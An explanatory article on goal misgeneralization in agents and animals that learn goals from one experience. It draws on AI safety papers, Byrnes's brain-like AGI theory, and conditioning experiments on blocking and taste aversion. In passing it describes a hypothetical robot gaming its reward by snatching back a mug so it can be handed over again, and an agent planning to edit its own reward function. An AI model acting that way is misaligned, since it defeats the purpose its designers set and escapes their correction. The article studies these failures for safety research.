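# Goal misgeneralization in agents that learn goals from single experiences

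## What goal misgeneralization is, and why learning from one experience raises it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of learning in which a system stays competent when its circumstances change but pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. The wrong goal fit what happened in training, so training did little or nothing to expose it. AI researchers have mostly studied this failure in programs that were trained for a long time. But animals and people can come to want or dread something after a single event, and some AI research aims to build machines that learn about as fast. A single event has many features, and it doesn't determine which of them the learner will later pursue or avoid.

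A hypothetical household robot hands its owner a blue mug in the kitchen one morning and receives its first reward. The reward comes from the *reward function*, a fixed rule that scores how well things are going. Here, the rule is a line of code that returns 1 whenever the owner takes a mug from the robot and 0 otherwise. (In an animal, innate brain circuits do the same job, giving pain and hunger bad scores.) The robot also has a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. It starts out blank, and the morning's event is the first thing to change it. The robot's knowledge of mugs, doors and people is stored separately in its *world model*, which covers what exists and what leads to what, whether or not any of it is worth having.

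A *model-based learner* chooses between plans by using its world model to predict their results. The robot is a model-based learner, and it takes the plan whose predicted result its value function rates highest. The reward function plays no part in that choice because it gives its score only after the robot has acted.

*Sample efficiency* means how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the first programs that used large neural networks to learn Atari games or chess from rewards needed many orders of magnitude more practice than human experts do. A robot that learns a goal in one morning is at the other extreme.

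### Wrong goals, incompetence and specification gaming

In the most general definition, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a system misgeneralizes its goal when it is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behaviour there fits some other goal. "Capable" provisionally means that the system would need little tuning to do the task well, compared with teaching it from scratch. A goal is whatever task the behaviour amounts to doing well, so the system need not represent a goal internally or desire anything.

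In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new setting, but its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a mechanical routine. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it would be if it were following one of many fixed, goalless routines.

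The two definitions can give different results. Suppose the owner moves to the garden for the summer and the robot keeps setting mugs down in the empty kitchen. If the robot could just as well carry them outside, this is goal misgeneralization under both definitions. If it cannot work the garden door, and a small amount of tuning would not teach it to, the case may still count under the test from Langosco and colleagues, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability.

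An incompetent agent usually does less damage than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot around a 3D world. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its own past rewards. Its score ended far below zero because it was good at following, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

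*Specification gaming* is a separate problem from goal misgeneralization. In specification gaming, the learner does what the reward function rewards, against the designer's intention. The robot's code gives a reward of 1 each time the owner takes a mug, so a robot that repeatedly snatches the mug back and hands it over again is exploiting a flaw in the code. The robot in the empty kitchen exploits no flaw and gets no reward. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two problems by their feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming and correct but underspecified in goal misgeneralization, meaning that several goals are consistent with it.

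Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, uses the term more narrowly. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised in 2026), he applies it to a learned value function that doesn't match the reward function, whatever the designer intended. In *Reward Function Design*, he gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug for fear of addiction. The brain's innate reward function would score the drug highly, but the learned value function gives a low score to the plan of taking it, and the person acts on that score. This counts as goal misgeneralization under Byrnes's definition, even though most people would call it good sense. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, apply the term even to systems with no value function, such as a language model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Byrnes's comparison is the natural one for animals, since they have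 no designer. The alternative is to treat evolution as the designer, as Langosco and colleagues do when they remark that people care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants.

### Why a history of rewards does not fix a goal

Shah and colleagues give a small example that doesn't involve a neural network. Alice wants an assistant program to book her flights. Her real preferences put a weight of −1 on cost, −5 on stops and −3 on flying at night. The assistant sees two of her past choices, in which she took a non-stop night flight over alternatives that had a stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also predict both choices, because the penalty on stops is large enough to determine them. An assistant that happened to learn those weights would book expensive night flights, the non-stop flights Alice likes least.

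Value functions have the same problem. Byrnes points out that many of them agree with an entire history of rewards but diverge on anything outside it. A penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying produce identical histories as long as every lie so far has been caught. A value function that assigns high value to receiving reward, whatever the cause, fits any history.

Suppose the event on the robot's one morning had five yes-or-no features: the object was a mug, it was blue, the owner took it, the place was the kitchen, and the time was morning. If the robot assumes that reward comes whenever some particular combination of these features is present, there are 31 possible combinations, since each feature is either in or out (2^5 = 32) and the empty combination is excluded. All 31 fit the event equally well. With k features there are 2^k − 1 combinations, so ten features give 1,023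 and twenty give more than a million.

A second delivery may or may not shorten the list:

| Second delivery | Combinations left if a reward comes | Combinations left if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of the first | 31 | 0 |
| Same, but in the living room | 15 | 16 |
| White mug, living room, evening | 3 | 28 |

Of the 31 combinations, 16 include the kitchen and so predict no reward for the living-room delivery. A reward would rule out those 16, and no reward would rule out the other 15. Changing three features at once is a gamble because a reward would cut the list to 3, but if none came, the robot could remove only 3 and would learn little about which change mattered.

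A *distinguishing case* is a situation in which pursuing the *intended goal* (what the designer wants pursued) and pursuing a *proxy goal* (something that went along with it in training) bring different rewards. A few well-chosen cases can quickly shorten the robot's list of possible goals. If the robot earns a reward for handing its owner a white mug in the living room in the evening, the remaining goals are "a mug", "the owner takes something" and the two together. Handing the owner a shoe earns nothing, which rules out "the owner takes something". Carrying a mug into an empty room also earns nothing, which rules out "a mug". Only the combination is left after these three events, whereas a thousand more blue mugs in the kitchen in the morning would not have narrowed the list.

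*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning. Situations where the best way to pursue the proxy is also a best way to pursue the true goal never give a training signal against the proxy, however many of them the agent sees. A few situations that do distinguish the two goals may not be enough either. If total reward ranges from 0 to 1 and one training situation in a hundred distinguishes the goals, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in those situations and nothing in the others, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best can therefore end on the wrong goal.

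Long training therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues repeatedly rewarded game-playing agents for reaching a coin at the far end of a level, and the agents learned to head for the far end rather than for the coin. But long training does expose an agent to more varied situations. A robot that needs ten thousand rewards before it does anything reliably will probably make some of its deliveries in the evening and in the living room, because life in a house varies, and those deliveries shape its values while the values are still weak. A robot that forms a firm goal on its first morning starts acting on it that afternoon. If the goal is "mugs in the kitchen", it will take mugs to the kitchen, and it may not come across the living-room case for a long time.

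### What the learner brings to the event

The figure of 31 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it applies to a learner that already assumes a good deal. Five yes-or-no features describe 32 possible situations, and a reward rule could give a reward or not in each. The one event shows the outcome in only one situation, so 2^31 rules (more than two billion) fit it, differing in the other 31 situations. A learner with no assumptions could not conclude anything about the next delivery.

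Such assumptions are called *inductive bias*. Botvinick and colleagues explain that a learner with a stronger bias needs less data, provided the bias suits the problem. If it does not, the narrow set of guesses that made learning fast may leave out the right answer.

Some biases come from earlier learning. In an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, which Botvinick and colleagues describe, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which had food beneath it. The monkeys saw each pair for six rounds, with left and right sometimes reversed, before getting a new pair. After many pairs, they needed only one round with a new pair to learn which object to take. One round was enough because the earlier reversals had been distinguishing cases, which taught the monkeys to choose by object rather than by position.

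Attention also limits which goals a learner considers. A robot that registers only the mug and the owner has three combinations to choose among and can't consider the kitchen. This helps if those two features are the ones that matter, but otherwise it can lead the robot to the wrong goal. Prior beliefs also affect how far a learner generalizes value to things it has never tried. *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Gershman and Niv, 2015) uses this idea to study people's responses to novel options.

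*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes how a program can generalize from one example of a concept by first proving why it is an example. Given a red box resting safely on a blue end table, the program uses its background knowledge to prove that the box is lighter than the table. The proof uses the box's volume and density and the fact that the other object is an end table. It doesn't use the colours, so the program drops them and produces a rule that covers any object light enough to rest safely on an end table.

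It's an attractive model of how one mug could be enough, but it requires a definition of what to recognize, which a learner of goals may not have. The program starts with such a definition ("safe to stack" means that the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter), but the robot has no definition of what earns reward. It can explain how the mug got to the kitchen and guess that the owner was thirsty, but it does not know which part of the event earned the reward.

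*Credit assignment* is the process that determines which features of a situation take on value from a reward. Byrnes argues that credit can go only to concepts already in the learner's world model. A robot with no concept of its owner's convenience cannot come to want it, however well chosen the reward is. Credit also depends on what the learner believes caused the outcome, even if that belief is wrong. In Byrnes's example, if Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her twin Jessa, that person will afterwards be skittish around Jessa.

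### Facts, habits and desires

Harlow's monkeys liked food before the experiment began. One round taught them where the food was, and they acted on the desire they already had. A good deal of impressive one-event learning may work this way, changing the learner's world model without changing what it wants.

According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, psychologists distinguish actions that an animal performs with the goal in memory from habits, which run more automatically, and extended repetition can turn an action into a habit. The standard test is to make the reward unappealing and see whether the animal keeps working. In an early experiment by Adams, described in the review *Investigating habits*, animals learned to work for a reward, which the experimenter then paired with a drug that causes nausea. When the animals returned to the task,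 with no rewards on offer, those that had not trained for long worked less, because they had been acting for the sake of a reward that no longer appealed to them. If an animal keeps working as before, its behaviour counts as habit. However, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits when they don't make the reward unappealing enough.

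A *desire* is a learned positive value attached to a concept in the world model, and an *aversion* is a learned negative value. A desire can guide plans the learner has never tried. If the mug cupboard is locked, a robot with only a habit of opening it still reaches for the handle. A robot that only knows where the mugs are has no reason to fetch one. A robot that wants its owner to have a mug looks in the dishwasher or orders a new one.

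Habits usually take repetition, so a single event mostly leaves behind facts and desires, and mistakes in the two are corrected differently. A robot with a false belief about the cupboard finds out when it opens the door. A misplaced desire can persist through any number of accurate observations, because learning that the kitchen is empty does not by itself make mugs in the kitchen less attractive. The desire is corrected only when the reward is lower than the value function predicted, and by then the robot has carried out its plan. That delay hardly matters for a mug, but Byrnes notes that it makes the correction too late for some plans, such as one to edit the reward function itself. Explaining why an animal, a person or a machine wants something after one event therefore requires knowing exactly what it was exposed to, which features of the event it went on to pursue or avoid, and what,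 if anything, corrected it.

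## How one reward could create a lasting desire: the example of a first slice of cake

Byrnes's main example of a desire that begins with one event is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake covered in green marzipan. In the example, revised in January 2026, Byrnes tries the cake once, finds it delicious, and two years later is still planning how to get more, such as by dropping hints to family before a birthday. Byrnes explains the steps in between with a larger theory of how the brain produces motivation and how a future AI built on similar lines would acquire its goals. This is one researcher's theory, and the evidence is much better for some of its steps than for others.

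### From the first bite to a plan

In *Two subsystems* (revised in 2026), Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, to a "Learning Subsystem" that starts life without useful content and acquires it through experience. This subsystem contains both the world model and the value function. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the "Steering Subsystem". Its circuits are innate, and they contain the reward function.

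The cortex first builds a world model by learning to predict what the senses will deliver next. This learning needs no reward, because the next sensory input shows whether each prediction was right. Over the years it produces a huge web of connected concepts, including grass, standing up and slices of prinsesstårta. Before the first bite, Byrnes already has a concept of eating this cake and would say, if asked, that it will probably be very good. But this is just a belief, and the value function predicts something only mildly pleasant.

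When the cake reaches the tongue, the taste signals take two routes. One leads to the taste area of the cortex and provides input to the world model. The other leads to the brainstem, where innate circuits respond to the taste and texture in light of the body's current state. These circuits trigger salivation, hormones and a change in heart rate, and they score the event as very good. Because the score is much higher than the value function predicted, a correction signal changes the value function so that from then on it predicts a high score whenever the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" is active.

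The innate circuits alone can detect certain tastes, but they cannot represent a bakery or a birthday. The correction attaches value to a concept in the world model, and that concept is connected to bakeries, birthdays and everything else Byrnes knows. In Byrnes's theory, the value function is one of perhaps hundreds of predictors that learn from the same bite. Others learn to predict salivation or goosebumps, but most of those matter only in the last seconds before eating. Long-range plans depend mainly on value, although in humans hunger or nausea can also affect them.

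The last step is planning. Thoughts about the cake range from idle musing, through a possible plan and a firm decision, to lifting a forkful to the mouth. The value function has already learned from many other pleasures that the most "real" of such thoughts tend to come just before the reward, and that less real thoughts tend to come before more real ones. So once the cake itself has value, the whole series of thoughts gains value too, with the most real thoughts gaining the most. The brain keeps thoughts with positive value and drops those with negative value. Moving from a daydream to the bakery's phone number raises the value of the current thought, and drifting back lowers it, so the process tends to end with an order for cake. Phoning the bakery appeals to Byrnes, even though he has never been rewarded for it, because his world model links the call to the cake.

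Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of this planning step. The correction step is easier to describe precisely, because a few lines of arithmetic can reproduce it.

### The same bite in numbers

Byrnes suggests that the correction works roughly like gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which changes each number in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The simplest value function to try this on is a linear one. Each feature of a situation has an activity x, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and a weight w. The value of the situation is the sum of the weights of the features that are present:

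V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If a reward r arrives, the error is δ = r − V. The slope of ½δ² with respect to any one weight is −δx, so reducing the error means moving each weight by some fraction α of δx:

w ← w + αδx

The fraction α is the *learning rate*. An absent feature has x = 0, so its weight doesn't change. Psychologists know this rule from the Rescorla–Wagner model, which describes how animals learn what predicts food or pain.

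Suppose Byrnes eats the first slice in a café with a friend. Five features are active: cake, marzipan, green icing, café and friend. All the weights start at 0, the reward is 10 and α is 0.2. The predicted value is 0, so the error is 10, and each weight rises by 0.2 × 10 × 1 = 2. The five weights now add up to 10, so the predicted value of a second identical slice would match its reward and the error would be zero.

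One bite is enough here only because the learning rate times the number of active features happens to be 1. With three active features, the prediction would have reached 6 and left an error of 4 for later slices to correct. With ten, it would have overshot to 20.

The weights also give values to situations that Byrnes has never been in. *The technical alignment problem* describes a value function as doing much the same with any new thought, matching pieces of it to older thoughts that did lead to rewards. If only the taste of prinsesstårta earns a reward, the predictions compare with reality like this:

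| Imagined situation | Active features | Predicted value | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same cake at home, alone | cake, marzipan, green icing | 6 | 10 |
| A stale biscuit with green marzipan icing, at the café with the friend | marzipan, green icing, café, friend | 8 | 0 |
| Coffee with the friend at the café | café, friend | 4 | 0 |
| An hour alone at the café | café | 2 | 0 |

The first row shows a desire in the full sense, because it makes a plan that Byrnes has never tried attractive. But the second row scores higher, so a learner with these weights would pass up the cake at home and skilfully pursue a stale biscuit in the right company. The same calculation that created the desire for cake also gave the café a fifth of the credit for a taste it did nothing to produce.

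Correcting the mistake takes longer than making it. If Byrnes sits in the café alone and no reward comes, the error is −2 and the café's weight falls by 0.4, to 1.6. Each further visit removes a fifth of what is left, so after ten visits the weight is still about 0.2. The learning rate hasn't changed, but only one feature is now active, so each update closes a fifth of the gap that five features closed together. The correction isn't permanent, because with the café's weight so low, the next slice eaten there with the friend would bring more reward than predicted, and the café would regain about 0.36.

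Suppose a pianist is playing on the second visit, before any of these corrections. The cake is as good as before and the five old features already predict its reward, so the error is zero and the pianist gets no credit. This effect, called *blocking*, could also have prevented a desire for the cake. If excellent hot chocolate had already taught Byrnes to expect a reward of 10 from the café alone, the first slice of prinsesstårta would not have been a surprise, and Byrnes would have enjoyed it just as much but left with no desire for it.

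### Blocking in rats

The rule makes the odd prediction that an animal can repeatedly experience one thing followed by another and learn nothing from it. The psychologist Leon Kamin tested this on hungry rats that had learned to press a bar for food (*Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, 1967). Four times a day, while a rat was pressing, Kamin turned on a noise, a light or both for three minutes, ending with a half-second electric shock. A frightened rat presses less, so he divided the number of presses during the signal by the total during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means that the signal had no effect, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing.

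After training, Kamin presented the light alone. The groups had between 8 and 20 rats each, and their median ratios were as follows:

| Pairings with shock | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 with noise and light together | .05 |
| 16 with noise, then 8 with both | .45 |
| 24 with noise | .44 |
| 8 with both, then 16 with noise | .25 |

Rats in the first two groups saw the light come before a shock eight times. In the first group, the light stopped them almost completely. In the second, where the noise already predicted the shock, they responded to the light much like rats that had never seen it paired with a shock. The last group had the same pairings as the second, but in the opposite order, and feared the light even though they hadn't seen it for several days. So whether the rats feared the light depended on the order of the pairings as well as their number.

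The rats appear to have noticed the light, although Kamin first suspected they hadn't. When the light was first added to the noise, they pressed somewhat more than they had for the noise alone. Of 153 rats, 106 had a higher ratio and only 17 had a lower one. Kamin concluded that a shock teaches a rat something only if the shock is surprising. To test this, he raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when the light was added, and the rats learned to fear the light (a ratio of .14). When the shock was 4 milliamps from the start, the noise again blocked learning about the light (.36).

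The linear rule fits these results well. Once the noise fully predicts a mild shock, the error is zero and the rats learn nothing about the light, but a stronger shock brings the error back, so they learn something about it. The rule also predicts that brief training with the noise should block the light only partly. In a companion report, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin found a ratio of .26 after four pairings of noise and shock. After the full sixteen, even 24 pairings with both signals did not overcome the block. If the noise already predicts the shock perfectly, the rule also predicts that rats will learn nothing about the light the first time it appears with the noise. But they did learn a little, which showed up later as slightly faster learning when Kamin paired the light alone with shock. Kamin's explanation is that the added light had made the rats a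 little less certain of the shock.

Kamin also paired the light with a much fainter noise, without training the rats on either beforehand. With a mild shock, the rats learned to fear the light but barely feared the noise (.03 for the light, .42 for the noise). With a strong shock, either signal alone stopped the rats almost completely. Kamin interpreted this to mean that fear of both signals grew so fast that neither had time to block the other. If that holds more widely, a single intense event may attach value even to minor features that would have gained little from milder experiences.

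These experiments support the correction step of Byrnes's account much better than the rest of it. The rats needed several pairings to become fully afraid, and they were learning to fear a shock, although Kamin mentions that a colleague, H. M. Jenkins, got very similar results with pigeons that worked for food. We also can't tell from a rat that stops pressing a bar whether it can use what it has learned to make a new plan.

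### Which features get the credit

The linear rule gives credit to the features with x = 1, and Byrnes's rule gives it to whatever thought is active at that moment. An earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, compares the process to a little demon that edits an agent's desires without understanding the world or what the desires mean. When reward and desire don't match, the demon adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about.

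In the example of the mistaken twin, the victim was thinking of Jessa when the punch landed, and so developed an aversion to Jessa. Learning the truth corrects the victim's beliefs, but on Byrnes's account it does not directly remove the flinch. Someone who avoids Jessa because of the flinch also misses the harmless meetings that would wear it down. By contrast, someone who wrongly expects cake at a café is drawn to visit, and those visits correct the value they place on it. Feelings can mislead in the same way as faces. Byrnes retells a story in which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett felt butterflies on a date, took them for love, and realized later that evening that she had the flu.

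"Active at that moment" needs some care. Someone who is thinking about last night's television when a stranger punches them in the back should not come to dread the programme. To prevent this, the brain has to wait until the person's thoughts have turned to the punch before it assigns credit. Byrnes believes the brain mostly manages this, though the person may end up disliking the programme slightly. The length of the delay also depends on what is being learned. For example, nausea can become associated with a taste from hours before.

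Some features can never receive certain kinds of credit because the relevant predictor gets no input about them. Byrnes suspects that this is why rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock but not to feel sick at one that comes before vomiting. In the café example, such a limit would set the café's learning rate to zero. The other four features would still gain 2 each from the first bite, but no amount of cake would make the café attractive. Such limits prevent some mistakes, as long as the excluded features really are irrelevant.

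Byrnes calls the last rule "Finders Keepers". The first concept that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit, because it removes the prediction error that would let later concepts gain credit. A child learns that eating candy feels good. Years later, the person learns that certain brain signals accompany that feeling and predict it just as well. But the person already predicts the feeling from candy, so the new knowledge doesn't automatically make them want the brain signals. Byrnes offers this as one reason people who understand how reward works in the brain still mostly want ordinary things.

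### What reading can and cannot do

Byrnes has read neuroscience papers about cocaine and is sure that it would cause intense feelings, but has never taken it and is mostly indifferent to the idea. Byrnes's explanation is that reading updates the world model, while the value function changes only after a first-hand reward, so people become addicted to cocaine by using it and not by reading about it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* also gives the milder examples of hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which adds a fact, and enjoying a new activity, which adds a desire.

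Taken strictly, this would rule out too much, because people want many things they have only heard about. Byrnes's example is wanting to visit Paris without having been there. The theory can explain some of these desires as combinations of old values. In the linear example, a café in Paris that serves marzipan cake starts with a value of 6 before anyone visits it. Byrnes also allows that a thought can trigger a reward by itself, so imagining something may update the value function.

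A commenter on *Perils* goes further and argues that culture is a major source of values. Hardly anyone before the 18th century felt the universal compassion that utilitarians defend, the commenter writes, yet some people today feel it viscerally after enough exposure to the arguments. On this view, ideas can pass from the world model into the value function without a matching first-hand experience, and the cocaine example would show only that one dry paper is a weak stimulus. The disagreement matters for an AI that learns mostly from text because, in Byrnes's theory, reading would teach it many concepts it could want but make it want very few of them.

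### Would a daydream do just as well?

Byrnes rewrote the planning step after a reader objected to it. The objection was that if a thought is attractive because it strongly activates the idea of eating cake, then vividly imagining the cake should be more attractive than any practical step towards it. Looking up a cash machine on a map, so as to buy eggs and milk and then bake, barely brings the taste to mind, but only the trip to the cash machine leads to any cake.

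Byrnes answers that the cortex must also carry signals that distinguish a workable plan from a fantasy, since people can tell the two apart. The value function would learn early in life that those signals predict good outcomes. Fantasies would keep some value, because they occasionally turn into plans and a pleasant fantasy can be rewarding in itself. In the revised account, Byrnes therefore no longer takes a position on what makes a thought more or less "real", but still thinks that the strength of the activated concept is part of it.

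The reply is plausible and fits the fact that people both daydream and plan. But it makes the account harder to test, because nobody has identified the signals, and Byrnes infers them largely from introspection. It also means that the bite only has to put a value on the cake, since the ability to prefer a shopping trip to a daydream comes from years of other experience. A learner without that background might gain the same value from its first reward and do nothing useful with it.

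### A desire, a local drive or a borrowed routine

*Shard theory*, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, also starts from single rewards but expects them to create more local influences on decisions. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre CHAI, describes human values as such influences, called shards, which particular contexts activate. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuits respond. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and a "friendship" shard begins to form.

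In shard theory's account, the reward would strengthen the thoughts that came before the slice, such as suggesting the café or looking over at the cake counter, and mainly in similar situations. In Byrnes's version, the value attaches to the idea of eating the cake, which can come up anywhere. The two accounts differ most just after the first bite. It would favour Byrnes's account if the thought of the cake appealed to someone in a dentist's waiting room the next day, and shard theory if the desire arose only in cafés or with that friend. The difference shrinks after long experience, because a mature shard can use the world model too. *shard theory is it true for humans* retells Pope and Turner's story of a baby who enjoys juice and learns first to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and eventually to model where it might be. It finds the emphasis on context similar to conditioning,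 but objects that shard theory ignores top-down influences in the brain, which could make the learning of values less local.

A local drive would affect fewer of the learner's plans, but it could also make goal misgeneralization harder to detect, because a designer who tested the learner outside the original context might never see the drive.

Another critic, writing in 2023, doubts that the example involves much planning. On this view, Byrnes orders cake a week ahead because he has learned socially to associate thinking about food with ordering it. The critic has enjoyed cake just as much but has never thought of ordering one so far in advance. The critic also asks how a brain could learn that ordering food brings food when the reward comes a week after the phone call, and suggests that much apparent long-term planning consists of routines that people copy from one another. For instance,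 school-leavers look at colleges largely because that is what people do at that age.

Byrnes's theory can answer the question about delay, because the link between ordering and receiving belongs to the world model, and a person can learn it by being told, without any reward. The critic has a stronger argument about which plans occur to people, since culture supplies many of them. But something still has to trigger a copied routine, and one delicious slice could explain why someone applies the ordering routine to prinsesstårta in particular. A better test would be to see what the person does when the routine fails. If the bakery closes and the person learns to bake the cake, works out how to get one from Sweden or befriends a pastry chef, an association between hunger and ordering does not explain much of that behavior. If the person just orders something else, the association may explain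 most of it. Neither side has run such a test, and both rely heavily on introspection.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes writes that most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, probably reject the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, as do cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum. They hold that evolution supplies the mind with specialized structure. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with Byrnes, as does Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. It calls the two-part picture a "remarkable synthesis", although its writer had proposed a related idea in 2016, that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain.

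The correction rule would still hold if the opponents were right, since it works the same way whether the concept of food is learned or inborn. But the list of features that compete for credit would change. A brain with an inborn idea of food might treat the cake as the obvious cause of the pleasure and hardly consider the café or the green icing, so one bite would usually produce the right desire. An AI with the same learning rule but no inborn ideas would learn just as fast, but would be more likely to end up wanting the café.

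## Illness after a meal: aversions learned in one trial

Nausea is the clearest case of an animal having an inborn idea of what caused its experience. A rat that drinks something new and later feels sick will usually refuse that flavour afterwards, even if it was ill only once. Psychologists call this *conditioned taste aversion*, and it happens in people too. A child who eats mushrooms at lunch and gets carsick on a mountain road that afternoon may hate mushrooms afterwards, although the road caused the nausea. This is goal misgeneralization in Byrnes's sense, because the innate reward circuits never gave mushrooms a bad score.

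### Bright, noisy, sweet water

In the 1950s John Garcia, a psychologist at a US Navy radiation laboratory in San Francisco, noticed that rats made ill by radiation avoided water from plastic bottles but drank it from glass ones. According to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015), he suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste. He then gave rats saccharin-sweetened water during irradiation, and after a single pairing they avoided saccharin for more than a month. They seldom avoided the compartment where they had been irradiated.

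Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, compared rats' avoidance of tastes with their avoidance of sights and sounds. Each lick at a spout delivered saccharin-sweetened water and set off a flashing light and a clicker. Some rats then became ill from radiation or an injection of lithium chloride, and others received foot shocks. After several sessions, the researchers tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water much more than unsweetened water accompanied by the light and noise, while the rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

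The linear rule from the cake example would have given all three cues equal credit, since they were always present together. Giving taste a higher learning rate would not fix the rule, because the rats associated shock with the light and noise instead. The learning rate has to depend on both the cue and the outcome. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper. The laboratory then repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the cues. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid a particular taste.

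The 1966 experiment became a textbook classic, but it had no control groups and used several sessions rather than one. Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that illness makes rats wary of any new taste for a while, and a shock makes them wary of new lights and noises for a few minutes. If the sessions were close together, wariness left over from one could have affected which cue the rats noticed in the next.

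Miller and Domjan ruled this out in 1981 with a single session. Rats licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received lithium, a shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the rats given lithium got a shock, and those given a shock got lithium. By the test, these rats had all experienced both punishments and differed only in which one had followed the cue.

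| Cue | Illness followed | Shock followed |
|---|---|---|
| Taste of saccharin | Rats almost stopped drinking | No sign of learning |
| Flash of light | No sign of learning | Rats almost stopped drinking |

Adult rats might have learned this pattern from experience, since every meal gives them a taste followed by feelings in the gut. To test this, Domjan's laboratory used newborn pups, whose eyes and ears are still closed, and replaced the light with a smooth cardboard floor. One-day-old pups already avoided the taste but not the floor after illness, and the floor but not the taste after shock. Domjan concludes that the bias probably has a strong genetic basis. But the evidence comes from few laboratories, and by Domjan's count, fewer than a dozen of the roughly three thousand papers on taste aversion make the full comparison.

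### Hours between the meal and the nausea

The one-day-old pups learned only when the lithium came immediately after the taste, and a delay of 30 minutes was too long. Adult rats can learn across much longer delays, so this ability must develop separately from the bias towards tastes. Garcia's laboratory found aversions when a nausea-inducing drug came as much as 75 minutes after the saccharin, at a time when most psychologists thought the limit was a few seconds.

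Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, measured the limit more precisely. They let rats drink saccharin for the first time and injected them with lithium between 1 and 20 hours later. Rats learned the aversion at every delay up to 8 hours but not at 20. With a lithium solution about a sixth as strong, they learned it at 4 hours but not at 5. Rats that became ill an hour before tasting the saccharin developed no aversion to it.

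The brain must keep a record of the taste during those hours. Adaikkan and Rosenblum looked for it in the insular cortex, which processes taste. After a new taste, an enzyme there called CaMKII was more active than usual from half an hour to three hours later, but not at five hours. When they blocked the enzyme 25 minutes after the drink, the rats learned a weaker aversion, whether they got lithium at three hours or at five. Blocking it at four hours made no difference to rats that got lithium at five. They infer that a new taste leaves a strong trace lasting about three hours and a weak one lasting up to eight, and that the weak trace cannot form without the strong one. The drugs never eliminated the aversion, and it is still uncertain where the brain keeps the weak trace.

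A trace explains how the taste remains available, but not how nausea becomes linked to it. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, recorded from individual neurons in the central amygdala of mice. While the mice drank a new flavour, 34% of these neurons responded, compared with 11% for plain water. Almost all of them quietened when the drinking stopped. The researchers moved the mice to a different chamber and, half an hour after the drink, used light to switch on a group of hindbrain neurons that normally signal sickness. The neurons that had responded to the flavour fired again, while those that had responded to water hardly reacted. Lithium had the same effect, unless the researchers had first destroyed the hindbrain neurons. The flavour neurons that the sickness signal reactivated most strongly also responded more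 strongly the next time the mice tasted the flavour.

This may save the simple version of Byrnes's credit rule, which would otherwise seem unable to assign credit to a flavour from half an hour ago. If the sickness signal itself reactivates the flavour, the rule can then assign credit to it. However, a half-hour delay is far shorter than an eight-hour one, and Zimmerman and colleagues do not yet know how well the signal picks out one recent flavour from among several.

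### New flavours take the blame

In the same study, mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid half an hour before an injection of lithium. Those that had never tasted it before developed a strong aversion, but those that had drunk it on the four previous days still preferred it to water, despite having been just as ill. Psychologists call this protective effect of familiarity *latent inhibition*. The psychologist Ilene Bernstein's review *Development of food aversions during illness* (1994) describes novelty as perhaps the most important thing that makes a food vulnerable to an aversion.

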